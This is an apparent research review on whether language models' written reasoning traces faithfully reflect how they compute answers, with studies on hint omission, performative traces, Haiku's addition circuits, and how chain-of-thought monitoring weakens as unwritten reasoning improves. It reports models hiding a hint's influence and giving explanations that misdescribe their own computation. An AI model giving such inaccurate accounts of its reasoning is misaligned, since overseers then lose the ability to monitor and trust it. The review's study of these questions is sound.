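Evidence that a trace is faithful doesn't rule out reactivity. A model that adds 347, 586 and 219 in writing may get 1152 by using the carries it wrote down, which would make its trace accurate. When the same model answers directly, it may estimate the carry from the neighboring column, as the small models that Baeumel and colleagues studied seem to have done, and still get 1152. The evaluator could therefore confirm that all 200 traces are faithful and still be wrong about how the model reached every direct answer.

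A model might also settle on 1152 before it writes anything, by the same shortcut it uses when answering directly, and then write out the schoolbook method. It would have used the same process in both runs, but the trace would not describe that process.

With models, evidence that a trace is faithful tends to weaken the case that the model works the same way without one, and vice versa. If the answer depends on the carries the model wrote down, the trace is more likely to be faithful, but the model can't have used written carries in a direct answer. If the answer doesn't depend on them, the model may well work the same way without writing them, but then the trace is a poor record of that work. The evaluator's inference is most plausible when the model internally goes through the same steps it would otherwise write, and she has to check this for each kind of task.

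### Does the trace describe its own run?

Researchers first came to doubt traces because models left out things that had clearly influenced their answers (reviewed in Du, Hoyle and colleagues, *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 2026). In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the traces and found signs that answers did not always depend on them, especially in larger models. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models with hints and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only about a quarter of the time.

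Newer studies examine traces step by step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether a model settles on its answer before the trace states it. They used nine open-weight models and seven sets of questions, including competition mathematics, logic problems and difficult science questions. They split each trace into steps, and after each step they translated the network's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. They counted a model as settled when the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and then checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

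Agreement depended more on the questions than on the model. Llama 3.1 8B reached 91% on a set of logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B reached 4% on a set of planning problems. Training a model to reason at length did not reliably raise agreement. Li and colleagues compared three Qwen models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Average agreement rose by about 6 points in one pair, fell by 11 in another and barely changed in the third.

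Li and colleagues' software flagged about 168,000 mismatches and classified 58.0% of them as steps where the text continued after the model's internal answer had stabilized. When the researchers replaced some of this text, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, so much of it probably contributed nothing to the answer.

The overall agreement of 61.9% is weaker evidence against faithfulness than it looks. A model that has written down the units and tens of a sum could work out 1152 before writing it. It would have settled early, but the trace would still describe how it got there. A short answer such as "3" or "B" can also appear in a trace long before the model settles on it, which would produce mismatches in the opposite direction. Because the method tracks only the probability of the correct answer, it can't detect when a model settles early on a wrong one.

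Li and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy most. This would be strange if settling on an answer early meant that the model didn't need to write out its reasoning. Perhaps it needed the first few steps to find the answer and then kept writing.

#### Right answers from invalid traces

A trace can also reach the right answer through a faulty solution. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models (124 million parameters) on artificial word problems. A typical problem gives facts about how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many organs each manatee has, and the model must work out the number of organs in each marsh. The software that generates a problem also records which quantities the solution depends on, so a program can check each step of a trace.

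The training problems required up to 15 operations, and all the training traces were correct. On test problems with 23 operations, the model answered 58% correctly, but 31.6% of these correct answers followed an invalid trace. More than half of the invalid traces contained no errors of arithmetic or form. They went wrong only by using a quantity that didn't belong at that point in the solution, which a person skimming could easily miss.

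Some of these traces are less wrong than "invalid" suggests, because the program rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even when that quantity has the same value as the right one. Some of the correct answers may also be luck, since all answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22 and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. But luck can't easily explain all of the cases. Out of every 100 problems, the model solved about 40 with a valid trace. Getting 15% of the other 60 right by luck would add nine correct answers, but the model got about 18 right with an invalid trace.

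Puduppully and colleagues also trained some models on traces with 10% of the text scrambled, and others on traces from unrelated problems. The table shows the share of correct answers by number of operations.

| Training traces | Up to 15 | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

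None of the traces these models wrote passed the check. The model trained on slightly scrambled traces did as well as the one trained on correct traces, so its garbled text presumably still held useful partial results. The model trained on unrelated traces wrote nothing useful about the problem it was given, yet it solved almost every problem with up to four operations and 82% to 96% of those with five to seven. It must have worked these answers out internally, perhaps using the irrelevant text as filler. On longer problems, its accuracy fell to roughly the level of always answering 0.

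Puduppully and colleagues stress that they did not measure faithfulness. A model that used the wrong quantity may have accurately written down what it did. But a right answer doesn't guarantee a sound trace. The gap also widened as problems became harder than those in training, so an evaluator who has checked traces on easy problems shouldn't assume that traces on hard ones are equally sound.

#### Which steps matter

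Even when a trace is sound, readers may misjudge which parts of it led to the answer. Du and colleagues measured a step's importance by having a model continue its reasoning many times from just before the step and from just after it, and comparing how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two steps began with almost the same words about a possible mistake. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second identified a sign error in the position of a point and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

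Du and colleagues applied this measure to 180 mathematics questions and found that few steps made a clear difference. Other language models, used as judges, were poor at identifying these steps from the text. A specially trained judge did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer but still did poorly on traces that ended in a right one.

A step can have no effect on this measure and still be necessary. If a model multiplying 24 by 36 stops just before "6 × 24 = 144," it will almost certainly write that line when it continues, so its chance of getting 864 is the same before and after the line. Du and colleagues seem to overlook this when they infer that Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode on, had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. In 61% of its traces with the mode on, the model's chance of getting the right answer stayed above 50% throughout, compared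 with 24% with the mode off. The numbers would look the same if it had reliably solved those problems by writing out every step.

### Does the model work the same way without writing?

To compare a model's written method with its direct one, researchers need to know how it answers directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the network out of features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts such as "Texas," and used it to identify which features led to an answer. They then strengthened or suppressed those features in the original model to see whether its answer changed.

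In one test, Haiku correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin." Features for Texas were active as it reached this answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento." If Haiku had reasoned in writing, it would probably have noted that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. That trace would have described fairly well how Haiku reached its direct answer, but it would have left out a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operated alongside the two steps.

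For addition, however, Haiku's explanation didn't match its computation. When it added 36 and 59 directly, one group of features estimated the sum. Another worked out the last digit, using something like a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. To test the table, Lindsey and colleagues used another sum, whose answer was 1995. When they replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the answer changed to 1998. But when they asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

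Haiku gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation is not a reasoning trace, and its inaccuracy doesn't show that Haiku's traces are unfaithful. If Haiku had written the same words before answering, it might well have used the carry. The explanation would then have accurately described how Haiku reached that answer, though still not how it reached the one it gave directly.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models use another unfamiliar method, representing numbers as points on a spiral and adding them by a kind of rotation, similar to turning the hand of a clock. A model asked to show its working for a sum is unlikely to describe anything like this.

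Explanations of direct answers can also be right. Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and had it suggest one more symptom to ask about. Haiku answered "visual disturbances" and then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active when it chose the symptom, and suppressing them changed its choice, so it was right about the diagnosis behind its answer.

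These examples can't show how often a model's direct method matches the method it would write out. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from that quarter.

#### The same answer by different methods

Most evaluators can't trace a model's internal steps, so they may be tempted to infer them from its answers. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested OpenAI's models on 150 puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. One adapts the puzzle about lilies on a lake. A colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave on day 60, and the model must say how many days it took to fill half the cave. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59.

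ChatGPT-4 got 95% of the puzzles right when it was free to write out its reasoning, which it did in 84% of its responses. When the prompt asked for the shortest possible answer and no explanation, it never reasoned in writing and still got 88% right. So it must have answered at least 83% of the puzzles correctly with both prompts.

The model may still have used different methods. When ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its solution to the bat puzzle, it set up an equation and took logarithms. But a model could also learn that the answer to these doubling puzzles is always one less than the number in the question. Hagendorff and colleagues found that an older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, could learn something like this from a few examples. It solved 12% of the doubling puzzles without help and 92% after the prompt included seven solved examples. An evaluator who read a trace that used logarithms could not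 tell from it that a direct answer of "59 days" might have come from subtracting one.

#### Comparing errors

Wrong answers can be more informative, because two methods that give the same right answers often make different mistakes. When GPT-3-davinci-003 answered the 150 puzzles directly, it gave the tempting wrong answer to 80% and another wrong answer to 15%. When Hagendorff and colleagues told it to use algebra, it gave the tempting answer to only 29% and other wrong answers to 43%. Many of its written errors came from poorly planned or executed algebra, which can't explain why it said "30 days" when answering directly.

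An evaluator can design items for this purpose. A model that estimates the carry from the neighboring column should often get 347 + 586 + 269 wrong but usually get 347 + 586 + 219 right, while a model that carries in writing should do equally well on both. If a model's errors are concentrated in sums like the first when it answers directly but not when it reasons in writing, it is almost certainly using different methods. If the errors follow the same pattern in both conditions, a single method is more likely, though two methods can share a weakness, such as difficulty with long numbers.

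#### Comparing internal activity

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B at every token of their written reasoning on 25 tasks. They then gave each model the same question, asked for a direct answer, and replaced its internal state just before it answered with one of the recorded states. Only 17% of Llama's recorded states and 28% of Qwen's led to the right answer.

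These percentages don't measure how much the two conditions have in common. Many of the recorded states come from the middle of a sentence and may lead the model to continue that sentence instead of answering.

In a second, more informative experiment, Mehrafarin and Konstas combined the states that had worked and those that had failed for each question into one adjustment to the model's internal state. With this adjustment, Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% while it wrote only about 19 tokens per question. With ordinary written reasoning, its accuracy was 69%. Selecting the states required the correct answers, so the model could not have reached 85% by itself.

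When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the adjustments over all the questions in a task, Llama's accuracy stayed at 46%. The useful part of the adjustment was therefore specific to each question, which fits the idea that the written text stores partial results that a direct answer lacks. If written reasoning helped mainly by putting the model into a general problem-solving state, the averaged adjustment should also have raised accuracy.

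A model may also keep using the direct method while it writes out its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which written reasoning activated different internal features from direct answering. It also cites Dutta and colleagues, who found that models solving a problem step by step pursue a shortcut at the same time, and that the two routes merge in the later layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that models often follow several routes in parallel while they write. An evaluator can't tell from the trace which route produced the answer.

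### As unwritten reasoning improves

Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. In a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, reason better without a trace. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. The study also found that some changes to the network's design help.

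draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. The post also mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes the text through the same layers more than once. If the report is right, the model can carry out more steps in sequence before each token and has less need to write them down.

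As direct answers improve, scores with and without written reasoning will move closer together. Similar scores won't show that the model works in the same way in both conditions, because a model that can find the answer without writing has less need to use what it writes. Its traces may therefore become less faithful. Du and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. A new model may be able to directly answer items that its predecessor could solve only by writing out the steps, so evaluators should repeat the comparison with direct answers for every new model.

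Wang and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. They consider both this ability and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model by reading its traces, but they expect this monitoring to become harder as models improve.

### When the scored answer has its own trace

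An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by scoring answers the model gives after reasoning in writing. A company that both uses and tests a model with reasoning on can read the traces that led to the scored answers, so it doesn't have to assume anything about how the model would have answered directly. Evaluators already test this way when they score flagship models whose reasoning they can't switch off.

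This is a good reply, and it gives evaluators an advantage over test developers, who can't have exam candidates think aloud. But the traces need to be faithful, so the evidence about early settling and unused steps still matters. Evaluators also have to read the trace from the scored run, because a second run may reach the same answer by another method.

The evaluator may not have access to that trace, since OpenAI's interface, for example, doesn't show it. And if the model reasons only selectively, some of the scored answers will have no trace. If she explains those answers using traces from other items, she again assumes that the model works the same way with and without writing. That assumption is particularly risky here because the model will mostly skip the reasoning on simple items, which it may answer from memory or by a shortcut.

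The reply also doesn't help anyone who needs to explain direct answers. For example, a company may turn off a smaller model's reasoning to save time and money, and its customers will then get answers without traces.

### The same inference about people

The assumption that verbalizing leaves the process unchanged is more plausible for people thinking aloud than for models, because people can keep intermediate results in mind without saying them. The near-zero average effect in the meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues also supports the assumption for people. An evaluator should start by assuming that a model uses a different process when it writes a trace than when it answers without one.

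But equal scores don't prove that talking leaves people's thinking unchanged. In Biehal and Chakravarti's consumer-choice experiment, for example, people who talked made the same choices as people who didn't, but reached them in a different way. Developers can get stronger evidence by comparing talking and silent students on more than their scores. In the cupcake item, a student who works out the number of batches and then stops will choose 15. If many silent students choose 15 and almost no talking students do, talking has probably led students to finish the calculation. Developers can also compare where students look on the page, or how long each item takes after subtracting the time spent speaking. Each measure on which the two groups match rules out some differences in their thinking, but there will always be others that no one has checked.

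Alternatively, developers can let students answer in silence and ask them immediately afterward how they did it. The report is then about the silent answer, so developers don't have to assume that students would have worked the same way while talking. But developers depend entirely on the report being accurate, and a student may describe the method she learned at school, as Haiku did, when she actually used another. Asking afterward also works best for short tasks, so it would suit many multiple-choice items but not a long proof.
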